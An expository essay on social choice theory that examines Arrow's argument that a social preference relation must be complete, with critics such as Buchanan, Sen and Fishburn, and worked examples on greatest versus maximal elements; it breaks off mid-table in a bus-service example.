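# Must a social preference relation be complete? Arrow's argument and its critics

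## Preference relations, completeness and Arrow's framework

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or interests into a collective decision or a ranking of options. The subject goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. Its modern form comes from the American economist Kenneth Arrow's book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Arrow asked whether any acceptable procedure could combine individuals' rankings into one ranking for their society. He proved that no procedure meets all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks mild on its own. Economists call this Arrow's impossibility theorem, and there is a large literature on which condition to give up.

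Arrow required the social ranking to be complete, meaning that of any two options, one must be at least as good as the other. He thought this could hardly be denied, since some social state always comes about. Critics answer that a society can end up in one state rather than another without the first being at least as good as the second.

### Comparing two options

The basic notion is weak preference. The formula xRy means that x is at least as good as y, for a person or for a society, and R by itself names the whole relation, that is, all the pairs for which this holds. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, define three further relations from it:

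- strict preference, xPy: xRy holds and yRx does not;
- indifference, xIy: both xRy and yRx hold;
- noncomparability, xNy: neither xRy nor yRx holds.

Indifference and noncomparability are easy to confuse, because in both cases neither option is strictly better. The difference is that a slight improvement to one option always breaks a tie, provided the ranking is transitive (defined below), but may leave noncomparable options noncomparable. Suppose a town can spend a bequest on a library or a clinic, and the clinic would be better if it were open one hour longer each week. If the library and the original clinic are equally good, the improved clinic must be better than the library. If they are noncomparable, the town may still be unable to rank the improved clinic against the library, because an extra hour a week may be too small a change to settle the comparison.

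A relation is complete if, for every x and y, xRy or yRx. Arrow called this property connexity. In a complete relation, N never holds. A relation is transitive if xRy and yRz imply xRz. A relation with both properties is an ordering, which is what people usually mean by a ranking from best to worst with ties allowed. A quasi-ordering is reflexive (every x is at least as good as itself) and transitive, but it may be incomplete. The town's options form an incomplete quasi-ordering if the improved clinic beats the original one and the library is noncomparable with both.

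Condorcet discovered the opposite failure, a relation that is complete but not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with three voters and three options. The first voter ranks the options A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority relation has APB, BPC and CPA. It is complete because each pair has a winner, but it is not transitive because the preferences form a cycle.

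Theorists have also studied weaker conditions than transitivity. A relation is quasi-transitive if its strict part P is transitive, even if indifference is not. Someone who cannot taste the difference between x and y, or between y and z, but can taste that x is sweeter than z, may have xIy, yIz and xPz, which is quasi-transitive but not transitive. A relation is acyclic if it contains no cycle of strict preferences of any length. Cohen's lecture notes, *Social Choice*, give the example xPy, yPz, xIz, which is acyclic but not quasi-transitive, because transitivity of P would require xPz. Every transitive relation is quasi-transitive and every quasi-transitive relation is acyclic, but neither converse holds. Completeness neither implies nor follows from any of the three conditions.

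Negative transitivity requires that if x is not strictly preferred to y, and y is not strictly preferred to z, then x is not strictly preferred to z. The strict part of an ordering always has this property, but the strict part of the town's quasi-ordering does not. The improved clinic is not strictly better than the library, and the library is not strictly better than the original clinic, yet the improved clinic is strictly better than the original.

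### Choosing from a menu

A ranking is useful for choice only together with some rule for getting from the ranking to an option. The set S of alternatives available on a given occasion is the menu, or in Arrow's vocabulary the environment. Arrow took the choice from a menu to consist of its greatest elements, the members that are at least as good as every member:

G(S,R) = {x in S : xRy for all y in S}.

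If G(S,R) has several members, they are tied for best and any of them may be chosen. G(S,R) may also be empty. The table applies the definition to the menu {x, y, z} under five relations. In the last row, x can stand for the improved clinic, y for the original clinic and z for the library.

| Relation on x, y, z | Complete? | Transitive? | Quasi-transitive? | Acyclic? | Greatest elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
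| xPy, yPz, xPz | yes | yes | yes | yes | x |
| xIy, yIz, xPz | yes | no | yes | yes | x and y |
| xPy, yPz, xIz | yes | no | no | yes | x |
| xPy, yPz, zPx | yes | no | no | no | none |
| xPy, xNz, yNz | no | yes | yes | yes | none |

The last two rows have the same final entry for different reasons. In the cycle, every option on the menu is worse than another one. In the quasi-ordering, no option is better than x or z, and they fail to be greatest only because neither is at least as good as the other.

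A menu of two options also has a greatest element exactly when the two are comparable. Anyone who defines choice as Arrow did and wants a choice from every pair is therefore committed to completeness. On a rival account, a chooser may take any maximal element, meaning one to which no other option on the menu is strictly preferred, so the town may choose either x or z.

### Arrow's conditions and his theorem

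Arrow's problem starts from a profile, a list of one preference relation per person. Arrow assumed that each of these relations is an ordering. A collective choice rule is a function that assigns a social preference relation to each profile. This definition does not require the social relation to be complete or transitive, so both properties can be treated as further requirements.

Two rules illustrate the effect of those demands. Under pairwise majority rule, xRy holds socially if at least as many people strictly prefer x to y as strictly prefer y to x. Under the unanimity rule, which Holliday and Kelley mention as an example of a transitive rule, xRy holds socially only if everyone considers x at least as good as y. Given Condorcet's three voters, majority rule produces the cycle. Under the unanimity rule, all three options are noncomparable with one another, with no strict preferences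 or ties, because the voters disagree about every pair.

In the form that has since become standard, Arrow's conditions on a collective choice rule are these.

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule yields a result for every possible profile of individual orderings. There are 13 ways to order three options when ties are allowed, so for three people the rule must handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers x to y, then xPy holds socially.
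- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).* The social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y. If two profiles agree on that pair, person by person, the social relation on the pair must be the same in both.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person whose strict preferences always become social strict preferences, whatever everyone else prefers.
- *Social ordering.* The social preference relation is always an ordering.

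IIA is the least transparent of these conditions, and a points system shows what it excludes. Suppose three people each give three points to their favourite option, two to the next and one to the last. In Cohen's example, Smith and Jones rank the options x, y, z, and Brown ranks them y, x, z, so x beats y by 8 points to 7. Brown then changes his ranking to y, z, x. Everyone still ranks x and y in the same order relative to each other, but x and y now tie socially at 7 points each. The points system therefore violates IIA. Majority rule satisfies it, because a majority comparison of x and y uses no information about z.

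In Arrow's non-dictatorship condition, a dictator is someone whose strict preferences match society's in every profile. Such a person need not have power over anyone, and where they are indifferent, other people's preferences may still determine the social preference.

By Arrow's theorem, no collective choice rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people greater than one.

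The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* observes that majority rule satisfies every condition except social ordering. The same is true of the unanimity rule. It gives a result for every profile, respects unanimous strict preferences, ranks each pair using only preferences over that pair, and has no dictator, since any one person's opposition can block a ranking. Social ordering requires both completeness and transitivity. Majority rule is complete but can be cyclic, while the unanimity rule is transitive but can be incomplete. The dispute here is about whether to require completeness.

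Arrow's demand for a social ordering contains two requirements, completeness and transitivity, which are easy to mistake for one. Arrow did not list social ordering as a separate condition; he wrote it into the definition of a "social welfare function", his term for the procedures he was studying. The economist Amartya Sen, who did much to develop the subject after Arrow, states the conditions informally in his Nobel lecture and includes the demand for a complete and transitive social preference under unrestricted domain (Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*). Because both presentations put completeness and transitivity together, a reader who is rightly worried by Condorcet's cycle may accept both on that ground alone. But a cycle is a problem because every available option is worse than some other, and this is no objection to an incomplete relation, which may well have options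 that nothing beats.

### What a social preference might be

The definitions do not settle what it means for a society to prefer x to y, and Cohen remarks that the meaning is "not so clear". Such a preference could mean at least three things, and the case for completeness is different for each.

A social preference may simply be a record of what the society chooses, just as economists often treat an individual's preferences as a summary of behaviour. On this reading, xRy might mean that the society would choose x, or would be as ready to choose x as y, when those are the two available options. Completeness then requires only that something gets chosen from any pair, which is hard to dispute if doing nothing counts as an option. But we can learn little from such a record about the merits of the options. A society that chooses x on some occasions and y on others may regard them as equally good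 or may have no view about how they compare, and its behaviour could be the same in either case.

On another reading, a social preference is the ranking that a voting procedure produces from ballots. Cohen treats the record of choices and the product of an institution as a single interpretation, but the two can differ, because societies also reach outcomes without voting. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow names voting and the market as the two main methods of social choice in capitalist democracies, and a market yields an outcome without anyone submitting a ranking of outcomes. Whether a voting procedure should produce a complete ranking is a question of design. An electorate needs to know who has won, which is a good practical reason to want a procedure that always yields a verdict. It is less clear why the procedure should also compare every pair of losing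 candidates. A committee that requires unanimity can manage with a very incomplete ranking if its rules set a default, such as keeping the existing policy when the members disagree.

In the 1950s the economist James Buchanan went further and doubted that a decision process ought to be consistent at all. As Cohen reports the argument, requiring consistency favours solid majorities over shifting coalitions of minorities, and makes it harder for a society to adopt a policy provisionally, test it and replace it with a new compromise. The argument chiefly attacks the transitivity half of Arrow's requirement, but it also shows that a property which seems essential to a rational person's preferences needs a separate defence when it is required of an institution.

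Finally, a social preference may be a judgement of what is better for society, such as an official makes when comparing two tax systems or a citizen makes when deciding which to support. Buchanan objected to this reading too, arguing that a collective judgement presupposes a society that exists apart from its members. His objection has force against the idea of a group mind, but much less against an official or a citizen who judges that one arrangement is better for the people living under it, since that judgement is the individual's own. Such a judgement also differs from a vote, since one can accept a referendum result as binding and still think the losing side had the better policy.

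The choice of reading also affects what information is relevant. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that Arrow's reliance on rankings alone is easier to justify for a voting method than for a method of evaluating welfare. Ballots often contain only a ranking, but a planner assessing welfare may have reason, as Sen has argued, to consider how much different people gain and lose.

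Completeness is most demanding on this last reading. It says that for any two states of society, however they differ in wealth, liberty, health or the distribution of each, one is at least as good as the other. The need to decide does not obviously support this claim, since an official who must sign one of two bills by midnight may sign one without believing that it is at least as good as the other. Arrow's 1950 article has "social welfare" in its title and begins with voting and markets. Because its framework covers both choice and welfare, it is easy to mistake an argument about what societies do for one about what is better for them.

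## Arrow's argument that completeness cannot be denied

Arrow defended the completeness of social preference in two ways. In the first edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he treated it as part of rational choice. In the second edition (1963), he argued that it could hardly be denied, because a society must end up in some state. Between the two editions, Buchanan objected that a society is not a person and has no rationality of its own.

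### From rationality to the impossibility of abstaining

The idea that a society needs a ranking in order to act appears before the book, in Arrow's 1950 article. There he considers the advice that society should abolish an excise tax and redistribute income and tax burdens in some way. He calls this "no prescription for action" until some principle determines which of the attainable income distributions society should choose. He identifies the principle with a social indifference map, which sorts options into groups of equally good ones and ranks the groups. But a principle that picked out one distribution would be enough for society to act, and a map of all of them is a much stronger requirement.

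In 1951 Arrow said he required a social ordering because it should "reflect rational choice-making" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He also thought that rationality required each individual's preferences to be complete and transitive, so he was asking of society what he had already asked of its members. *Public Choice* (2024), a history of the field, presents his question in the same way.

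Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected to this transfer of properties from individual to collective choice. He wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx, 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). Two neighbours each try to satisfy their own preferences, but living in the same town gives them no single purpose in common, as Essential Scholars (2023) explains, so there is nothing for them to maximise together. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock returned to the point in the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* of their 1962 book. They take the individual to be the only real decision-maker and argue that ordering collective choices by a social goal makes little sense unless one accepts an organic conception of the group.

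One reply is that Arrow never needed a group mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* points out that "preference" is to some extent a term of art in social choice theory, and that Arrow's use of "social preference" does not presuppose that groups have beliefs and desires. This answers the charge of mysticism, but it also removes the reason Arrow gave in 1951, which likened a society to a person. Even if a rational person's preferences are complete, that is no reason to expect R to be complete if R is nobody's preference, so Arrow needed a different reason.

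In the 1963 edition, Arrow argues separately for transitivity and completeness. He defends transitivity by appealing to path independence, the idea that a society's final choice should not depend on how it gets there. On page 118, in a passage Holliday and Kelley quote, he says that completeness, "when understood, can hardly be denied", because it requires only that society make some choice from any environment, or menu. He argues that nobody can abstain from the decision, since "some social state will prevail".

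The rest of the theorem depends on conditions that Arrow described in 1951 as "value judgments" expressing citizens' sovereignty and rationality, and a reader may reject a value judgment. His 1963 argument starts from something much closer to a plain fact. If the argument works, it should persuade Buchanan too, since states of society come about whether or not a society has purposes.

### The argument in four steps

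Arrow's remark is brief and relies on his definition of choice as the selection of greatest elements. Written out in full, the argument is this:

1. Some social state always comes about.
2. So a society makes a choice from every menu, including every menu of two options.
3. What a society rightly chooses from a menu is at least as good as everything else on it.
4. So of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.

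The last step uses the fact that a reflexive relation R is complete exactly when G({x,y},R), the set of greatest elements of {x,y}, is non-empty for every x and y. Suppose first that G({x,y},R) is always non-empty. Any member of it is at least as good as the other option, so xRy or yRx, and R is complete. Conversely, suppose R is complete and take any x and y. If xRy, then x belongs to G({x,y},R), because xRx as well. If yRx, then y belongs to it by the same reasoning. Holliday and Kelley reject Arrow's conclusion, but they accept that non-empty sets of greatest elements imply completeness.

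There is an earlier gap between premises (2) and (3). Premise (2) is that a society makes a choice, while premise (3) is about what it *rightly* chooses. To conclude that G is non-empty on every pair, one must also assume that every pair contains a state the society could rightly choose. This does not follow from the fact that some state will come about, since that state may not be the right one.

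The missing assumption is plausible. If a town must build either a library or a clinic, it would be strange to say that both choices would be wrong merely because the town cannot rank them. A critic of completeness can grant this and instead reject premise (3), by arguing that an option may be right to choose as long as nothing available is better. But then the argument depends less on the plain fact in premise (1) than Arrow's wording suggests, and much more on an account of right choice.

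### Whether a default is a choice

Premise (1) is nearly true by definition. A social state is a description of a society's condition, and a society is always in some condition. But one can doubt whether a society has chosen a state that merely comes about.

Suppose the will that left the town its money says the money goes to a museum in another town if the council has not spent it within a year. The councillors fail to agree on the library or the clinic in that time, so the museum gets the money. A social state has prevailed, but nobody voted for it, and every councillor may think it the worst of the three outcomes.

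One can still say that the council chose the museum by failing to agree. It knew about the deadline, and its members may deserve blame for letting it pass. But a council can be responsible for an outcome that is worse than the alternative. If everyone in the town strictly prefers the library to the museum, Arrow's own Pareto condition makes the library socially better, so the museum is not a greatest element of the menu. So if "choice" in premise (2) covers whatever happens by default, premise (3) applies only to some of the choices that premise (2) guarantees. If it covers only deliberate decisions, premise (1) does not guarantee that a society makes one.

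Some writers deny that societies choose anything. A review of Sen's *Rationality and Freedom* in The New York Review of Books mentions Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there are only individuals and their choices, and Buchanan, who criticized the idea of aggregating preferences into a "social choice". The reviewer says that much of Sen's book tries to answer such objections. A critic of completeness does not need to go this far. The critic can accept that a council voting under agreed rules makes a decision, in an ordinary sense, while doubting that its deadlocks are decisions too.

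A defender of Arrow might try to handle deadlock by listing its result as an option. The town's menu is then {library, clinic, museum}, and one of the three comes about whatever the council does or fails to do. At first sight, this undermines premise (2). If the result of inaction is on every menu, the library and the clinic never form a menu by themselves, and the proof above used menus of exactly two options.

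But suppose the library and the clinic are both strictly better than the museum. Then the museum cannot be a greatest element of the three-option menu. If the menu has a greatest element, it is the library or the clinic, and that option must be at least as good as the other. The argument therefore still requires a ranking of the two. It allows a pair to go unranked only if neither option is better than inaction, because the default can then be the greatest element. People mostly care about comparisons between improvements, so the objection that inaction is always possible does little to weaken the argument.

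### Whether every pair is a menu

Premise (2) also moves from actual choices to possible ones. On any actual occasion, a society faces one menu, and choosing from it requires much less than completeness. Five candidates, for example, form ten pairs. If one candidate is at least as good as each of the other four, that candidate is a greatest element, even if the six pairs among the others are all noncomparable. To show that every pair must be ranked, Arrow has to treat each pair as a possible menu.

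Arrow's text is slightly unclear on this point. When he stated the independence condition in terms of choices, he wrote of "a given environment", which could mean every environment or one in particular. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* argues that he must have meant every environment, since the theorem needs the stronger reading, and adds that every pair of alternatives is an environment. This is a good reason to attribute the assumption to Arrow, but not a reason to think it true.

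Arrow's example for the independence condition offers some support. He imagines that a candidate dies after the poll, so society must choose from the survivors. Deaths could reduce a long list to any two candidates, and the drafters of an electoral law cannot know in advance which two. Holliday and Kelley also take the demand for a result seriously, although they reject completeness. They object to voting rules that work only for some combinations of ballots, because a democratic constitution cannot reject all the votes and deliver no result whenever the ballots fail some mathematical condition. It is therefore reasonable to want an election procedure that can handle any pair of candidates.

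The assumption that any two alternatives could be the only ones available is less reasonable for social states in general. These include whole distributions of income and labour requirements, and a society may never be able to attain exactly two given distributions and nothing between them. We can still compare two such states in thought, but Arrow's argument was supposed to derive the comparison from the unavoidability of choice, so it does not apply to a choice that could never arise.

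Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, repeat Arrow's reasoning and make the hypothetical step explicit. They study procedures that turn people's incomplete rankings into a social ranking, which they insist must be complete because "ultimately a choice has to be made". They recognise that an actual choice resolves incompleteness only at the top of the ranking, so they ask us to resolve the rest by considering, hypothetically, every possible submenu as the feasible set.

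Their results show how demanding the requirement becomes when individuals themselves leave options unranked. Puppe and Tasnádi prove that, with at least three alternatives and all incomplete strict rankings allowed, no procedure with a complete social ranking satisfies both weak Pareto and a strong form of independence. Under this form, whether society ranks a over b may depend only on which people strictly prefer a to b. Even dictatorship fails. They first show that the two conditions would force some person to be a dictator, whose strict preferences society always shares, and then derive a contradiction:

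- Suppose the dictator has no opinion about any pair. The procedure must rank the options anyway, say a over b over c.
- The dictator now forms a single opinion, that c is better than a. Nobody else changes their mind.
- The set of people who prefer a to b is the same as before, and so is the set who prefer b to c. By strong independence, society still ranks a over b and b over c.
- By transitivity, society ranks a over c, which contradicts the dictator's one opinion.

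The problem arises because the procedure must compare alternatives that the dictator, the only person whose views count, does not compare. If the social ranking could be incomplete, it could copy the dictator's. That would still be a dictatorship, and so hardly attractive, but it would satisfy both conditions. The need to choose does not explain where the extra comparisons should come from.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) mainly studies social preferences that may be incomplete, but it includes a more cautious version of Arrow's thought, that society sometimes needs a complete preference to determine which alternatives are socially desirable in any situation. One approach it describes separates aggregating preferences from constructing a complete ranking. On this approach, the need to decide is a reason to construct a complete ranking, but not necessarily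 evidence that the individuals' preferences already contained one.

Fishburn (1974), in *Impossibility Theorems without the Social Completeness Axiom*, instead dropped the assumption that every pair is a possible menu. He adjusted the social ordering condition so that society no longer has to choose from pairs that could never be feasible. Arrow's impossibility often still holds after this change. Fishburn proved that an Arrow-type impossibility remains if the alternatives divide into two separate groups, each with at least two members, and any option from one group can form a menu with any option from the other, even if no pair within a group is ever a menu. He also proved variants, including one that requires strict social choices from pairs to be acyclic.

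A two-party system fits this description. Suppose Adams and Clark belong to one party and Baker and Davis to the other, and the general election always has one candidate from each. Adams never runs against Clark, and Baker never runs against Davis. Three voters rank the four politicians as follows:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | Adams, Baker, Clark, Davis |
| Second | Baker, Clark, Davis, Adams |
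| Third | Clark, Davis, Adams, Baker |

By majority vote, Adams would beat Baker by two to one, Baker would beat Clark by two to one, Clark would beat Davis unanimously, and Davis would beat Adams by two to one. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, even though every contest is between members of different parties.

The number of menus can be small. Twenty alternatives form 190 pairs. If they divide into a group of two and a group of eighteen, only 36 of those pairs cross from one group to the other, yet Fishburn's theorem still applies. Rejecting premise (2) thus blocks the argument for completeness, since nothing now requires a comparison of Adams with Clark, but it does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem.

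### When preference only records choices

If R only records what a society would choose from each pair, and some outcome would always come about, then Arrow's conclusion is undeniable. Premise (3) is then true of pairs by definition, because "at least as good as" means only "among what the society would choose".

Buchanan could accept completeness in this sense, as it attributes no purpose to society. However, R no longer shows which option is better, and it may even rank the worse option higher. In the bequest example, suppose that only the library and the museum are available, and the council would again miss the deadline because its members cannot agree on an architect. The record then has the museum strictly preferred to the library, even though everyone in town would rather have the library.

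Weak Pareto also changes meaning when the social preference relation is read as a record of choices. As a condition on what is better for society, it means that one alternative is better than another if everyone strictly prefers it. On the record reading, it becomes the false prediction that institutions always give a society what its members unanimously prefer. Someone who adopts the record reading to secure completeness must therefore defend Arrow's other conditions on the same reading, where they are no longer mild.

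The record reading does not even guarantee premise (3) for larger menus. In Condorcet's example, a society that decides by majority would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose it ends up with A when all three options are available. It would still choose C if only A and C were available, so A is not at least as good as C according to the record. The choices from pairs therefore make R complete, but the option chosen from the whole menu is not a greatest element.

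### Complete rankings that do not settle the choice

Completeness is not enough for choice even when R means what is better, since Condorcet's majority cycle is complete but has no greatest element. If R must be complete because choice is unavoidable, then it must also satisfy some further condition for the same reason.

For a finite set of options and a reflexive R, every non-empty menu has a greatest element exactly when R is complete and acyclic. Suppose that R is complete and that some non-empty menu has no greatest element. Each option x on that menu then fails to be at least as good as some other option y on it, and by completeness y is strictly better than x. Because the menu is finite, moving repeatedly from one option to a strictly better one must eventually lead back to an earlier option, which gives a cycle of strict preferences. So if R is also acyclic, every non-empty menu has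 a greatest element. Conversely, menus of two options require completeness, as shown above, and acyclicity is needed because a strict cycle would form a menu on which every option is worse than another.

Premises (2) and (3), together with the assumption that every menu contains something a society can rightly choose, therefore exclude majority cycles as well as noncomparability, which is more than Arrow used them to prove. They do not establish the full ordering he required, since a relation with xIy, yIz and xPz has a greatest element on every menu but is not transitive, so Arrow needed a separate argument for transitivity.

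Majority cycles also cast doubt on the opening premise. A legislature whose majority preferences form a cycle will still pass some bill or keep the existing law, so some social state prevails, just as it does when a council cannot rank its options. If this does not show that the majority relation has a best option, it is hard to see how it could show that two seemingly noncomparable options are really ranked.

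Holliday and Kelley point out that even a complete and transitive ranking may leave the decision open, because several options can tie for best. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation*, examines the extreme case, which he calls the "global stalemate", a procedure under which society counts as indifferent between all options, whatever its members prefer. The resulting relation is an ordering, and every option on every menu is a greatest element. Vannucci shows that this is the only procedure with a social ordering that satisfies independence and some very weak requirements of impartiality between outcomes and responsiveness to more than one person. It violates weak Pareto, since it leaves options tied even when everyone strictly prefers one of them.

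Suppose everyone in the town prefers both the library and the clinic to the museum, but people disagree about whether to build the library or the clinic. The unanimity rule puts the museum below both and leaves the library and the clinic unranked relative to each other. The global stalemate ranks every pair but gives the town no reason to avoid the museum.

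## Choosing an option that nothing available beats

Under premise (3) of Arrow's argument, a society may rightly choose only greatest elements. If so, every choice open to the town under the unanimity rule is wrong. The museum is worse than both the library and the clinic, but neither of those is at least as good as the other. Building the library is therefore, by this premise, no easier to defend than losing the money to the museum.

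The rival account lets the town choose any maximal element, and so build either. The set of maximal elements is

M(S,R) = {x in S : there is no y in S with yPx}.

An option belongs to G(S,R), the set of greatest elements, if it wins or ties every comparison, and to M(S,R), the set of maximal elements, if it loses none. Noncomparable options neither win, tie nor lose against each other, so in the town example M contains the library and the clinic but not the museum. Being maximal is the weaker condition, although the word may sound stronger. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls a greatest element "optimal" and describes a maximal one as "an alternative that cannot be bettered".

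### How the two sets are related

Sen (1997) sets out the relation between G and M in Theorems 5.1 to 5.3 of *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. The proofs below assume finite, non-empty menus and a reflexive R.

*Theorem 5.1. Every greatest element is maximal, but a maximal element need not be greatest.* If x is a greatest element, then xRy for every y on the menu. An option y is strictly preferred to x only if xRy fails, so nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to x. The converse is false because the library is maximal, since nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to it, but not greatest, since it is not at least as good as the clinic.

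*Theorem 5.2. Every finite menu has a maximal element exactly when R is acyclic.* If a finite menu has no maximal element, every option on it is worse than some other option on it, so the menu contains a cycle, as in the earlier argument about greatest elements. Conversely, the members of a cycle form a menu with no maximal element. Guaranteeing a greatest element on every finite menu requires completeness as well as acyclicity.

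*Theorem 5.3: G and M coincide if R is complete, or if R is transitive and G is non-empty.* Let x be a maximal element and y any other option. If R is complete, then xRy or yRx. Since y is not strictly better than x, yRx implies xRy, so xRy holds in both cases and x is a greatest element. Now suppose R is transitive and g is a greatest element. Then gRx, and since g is not strictly better than x, xRg. Since gRy also holds, transitivity gives xRy, so x is a greatest element.

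The second half of the theorem shows that, if R is transitive, the maximal rule permits exactly the same choices as Arrow's rule whenever Arrow's rule permits any. Replacing Arrow's rule with the maximal rule therefore makes a difference only on menus without a greatest element, where Arrow's rule permits nothing.

On those menus, a transitive R leaves at least two maximal elements that are noncomparable. If every pair of maximal elements were comparable, they would all be tied, since none is strictly better than another. Moving repeatedly from any other option to a better one eventually leads to a maximal element, so each of the other options is strictly worse than some maximal one. By transitivity, every maximal element would then be at least as good as every option on the menu, and G would not be empty.

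Transitivity is essential here, as a case of Sen's shows. Let xIy and yIz, with x and z noncomparable. No option is strictly preferred to another, so all three are maximal. Only y is greatest, because neither x nor z is at least as good as the other. G is therefore non-empty but smaller than M, which is possible because R is not transitive. If it were, xRy and yRz would imply xRz. A cautious chooser might favour y, the only option at least as good as both of the others. The maximal rule allows that choice without requiring it. But if xIy means that x is exactly as good as y, it is hard to see how the case could arise, since two things exactly as good as y should be exactly as good as each other. The case is easier to imagine if R represents rough judgements, such as "about as good as".

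### What is left of Arrow's argument

A critic can replace premise (3) with a weaker one:

(3′) Nothing on a menu is strictly better than what a society rightly chooses from it.

Given this premise, we can no longer infer anything about R from the need to choose from every pair. Every pair has a maximal element, because xPy and yPx cannot both hold. A society can therefore choose rightly from {x,y} whether x is better, y is better, they are tied or they are noncomparable. Larger menus do impose a condition on R, which by Theorem 5.2 is acyclicity. Arrow's observation that some social state will prevail therefore still counts to some extent against Condorcet's majority cycle, but it does not support completeness.

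According to Holliday and Kelley, Arrow's error was to consider only the choice of greatest elements and not the choice of maximal ones. Theorem 5.3 suggests why the difference was easy to miss. Arrow worked with orderings, and for an ordering G and M are always the same set. But they are the same because an ordering is complete, so an argument for completeness cannot assume that they are.

Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002) point out in *Maximal-Element Rationalizability* that the theory of rational choice, too, had analysed choice of greatest elements fairly thoroughly and choice of maximal elements much less, except where the two coincide. They trace the idea of rational choice as optimising back at least to the economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 connected rationality with "purposive" behaviour. They argue that a person or group can also act purposively without optimising a single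 ordering, by choosing maximal elements of an incomplete relation.

Premise (3) still has some merit. Suppose the council builds the library, and a resident who wanted the clinic asks why. If the library were a greatest element, the council could answer that it is at least as good as the clinic, but if the library is maximal but not greatest, the council can say only that the clinic is not better. This weaker answer may not satisfy the resident, though it does rebut the charge that the council passed over something better. A council that insisted on the stronger answer could build neither the library nor the clinic, and would then have to explain why it spent the money on the museum, which everyone considers worse than both.

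Sen also asks why y must be at least as good as x whenever x is not better than y. Completeness is not needed to give each comparison a definite answer, because when x and y are noncomparable, "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x" are both false. In his view, defending completeness because it would help with decisions begs the question, since maximality is adequate for reasoned choice. These points put the burden of argument on those who say that no options could be noncomparable, though they do not show that any are.

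### Choosing before the ranking is finished

Sen argues that the impossibility of abstaining, from which Arrow inferred that society must have a complete ranking, is a reason to allow for incomplete ones. The 1997 article uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging the options. The councillors, for example, have a year to spend the bequest. If comparing the library with the clinic takes eighteen months, they will have to choose before they have ranked the two, and a theory of choice that covers only complete rankings cannot guide them. If choices are often forced, then, that is a good reason to want a theory that also covers incomplete rankings.

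A defender of Arrow could reply that R is meant to be the ranking society would reach after full reflection, so judgements it has not yet worked out are no evidence that R is incomplete. That is a reasonable way to understand R, but then the fact that some social state will prevail is no evidence that R is complete, because people must act on the judgements they have at the time, which are the ones most likely to be incomplete. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, discusses the need to allow for incomplete preferences both in the theory of choice generally and in social choice.

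Sen illustrates the point with Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old fable that starves because it cannot decide between two haystacks. The donkey is usually said to be indifferent between them. Sen finds this unfair to the donkey, which would have to be remarkably foolish to starve when it could lose nothing by choosing either. He instead supposes that one haystack is probably larger or more luscious, but that the donkey cannot work out which. The menu is then {left haystack, right haystack, starvation}. Neither haystack ranks as at least as good as the other, so there is no greatest element. Both haystacks are maximal, but starvation is not, because either haystack would be better. The donkey can therefore avoid starving if it accepts a maximal option instead of insisting on a greatest one.

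The town is in much the same position, with the museum in place of starvation. In both cases, insisting on a greatest element leads to the one outcome that the existing ranking rules out.

However, the fable does not show that betterness itself is incomplete. In Sen's telling, one haystack very likely is better, but the donkey does not know which. Sen calls this tentative incompleteness, a gap that more information or thought might close, as opposed to assertive incompleteness, which remains when the reasoning is finished. A defender of Arrow can say that in the tentative case only our knowledge of the true ranking is incomplete. The fable does show that the donkey can choose sensibly without knowing which haystack is better, so its ability to choose is not evidence that it has a complete ranking.

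Choosing a maximal element of an unfinished ranking is risky, since the option may later turn out to be worse than another. But the councillors can rule out every option that is not maximal now without losing one that would come top of the finished ranking, provided they never withdraw a strict preference as they make new comparisons. If one option is strictly better than another now, it will still be strictly better later, so any option that is maximal in the later ranking must have been maximal in the earlier one. By Theorem 5.1, the same is true of any option that turns out to be greatest.

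Bossert and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a decision-maker has several possible future orderings and for now ranks one option above another only where those orderings allow it. They say the decision-maker will never reject a maximal option, whichever ordering materialises. This is too strong. If one possible ordering puts the library above the clinic and another does the reverse, both are maximal today, but the decision-maker will reject one of them under either ordering. An option is maximal if no alternative is at least as good on every possible ordering and better on at least one.

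Sen illustrates assertive incompleteness with the example of Ashraf, who is trying to stop a terrorist group. The group has threatened to destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent only one of these acts. Sen thinks Ashraf may reason as well as anyone could and still conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other things, and would rather lose Nineveh than see all of Syria destroyed. If the options also include catastrophes worse than both threatened acts, he has reason to avoid them and may choose either of the two remaining outcomes.

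Ashraf may not have thought hard enough, or the two outcomes may be equally bad. The example does not settle whether values ever leave two outcomes unranked. But if they do, Ashraf can still choose.

### Four policies for a bus service

A slightly larger example shows how much a group can decide with an incomplete ranking. A council has money for one change to its bus service. It can offer free fares to children, run buses until midnight, run them until ten o'clock, or leave the service as it is. The three councillors rank the policies as follows.

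| Councillor | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | free fares, midnight buses, ten o'clock buses, no change |
| Second | midnight buses, ten o'clock buses, free fares, no change |
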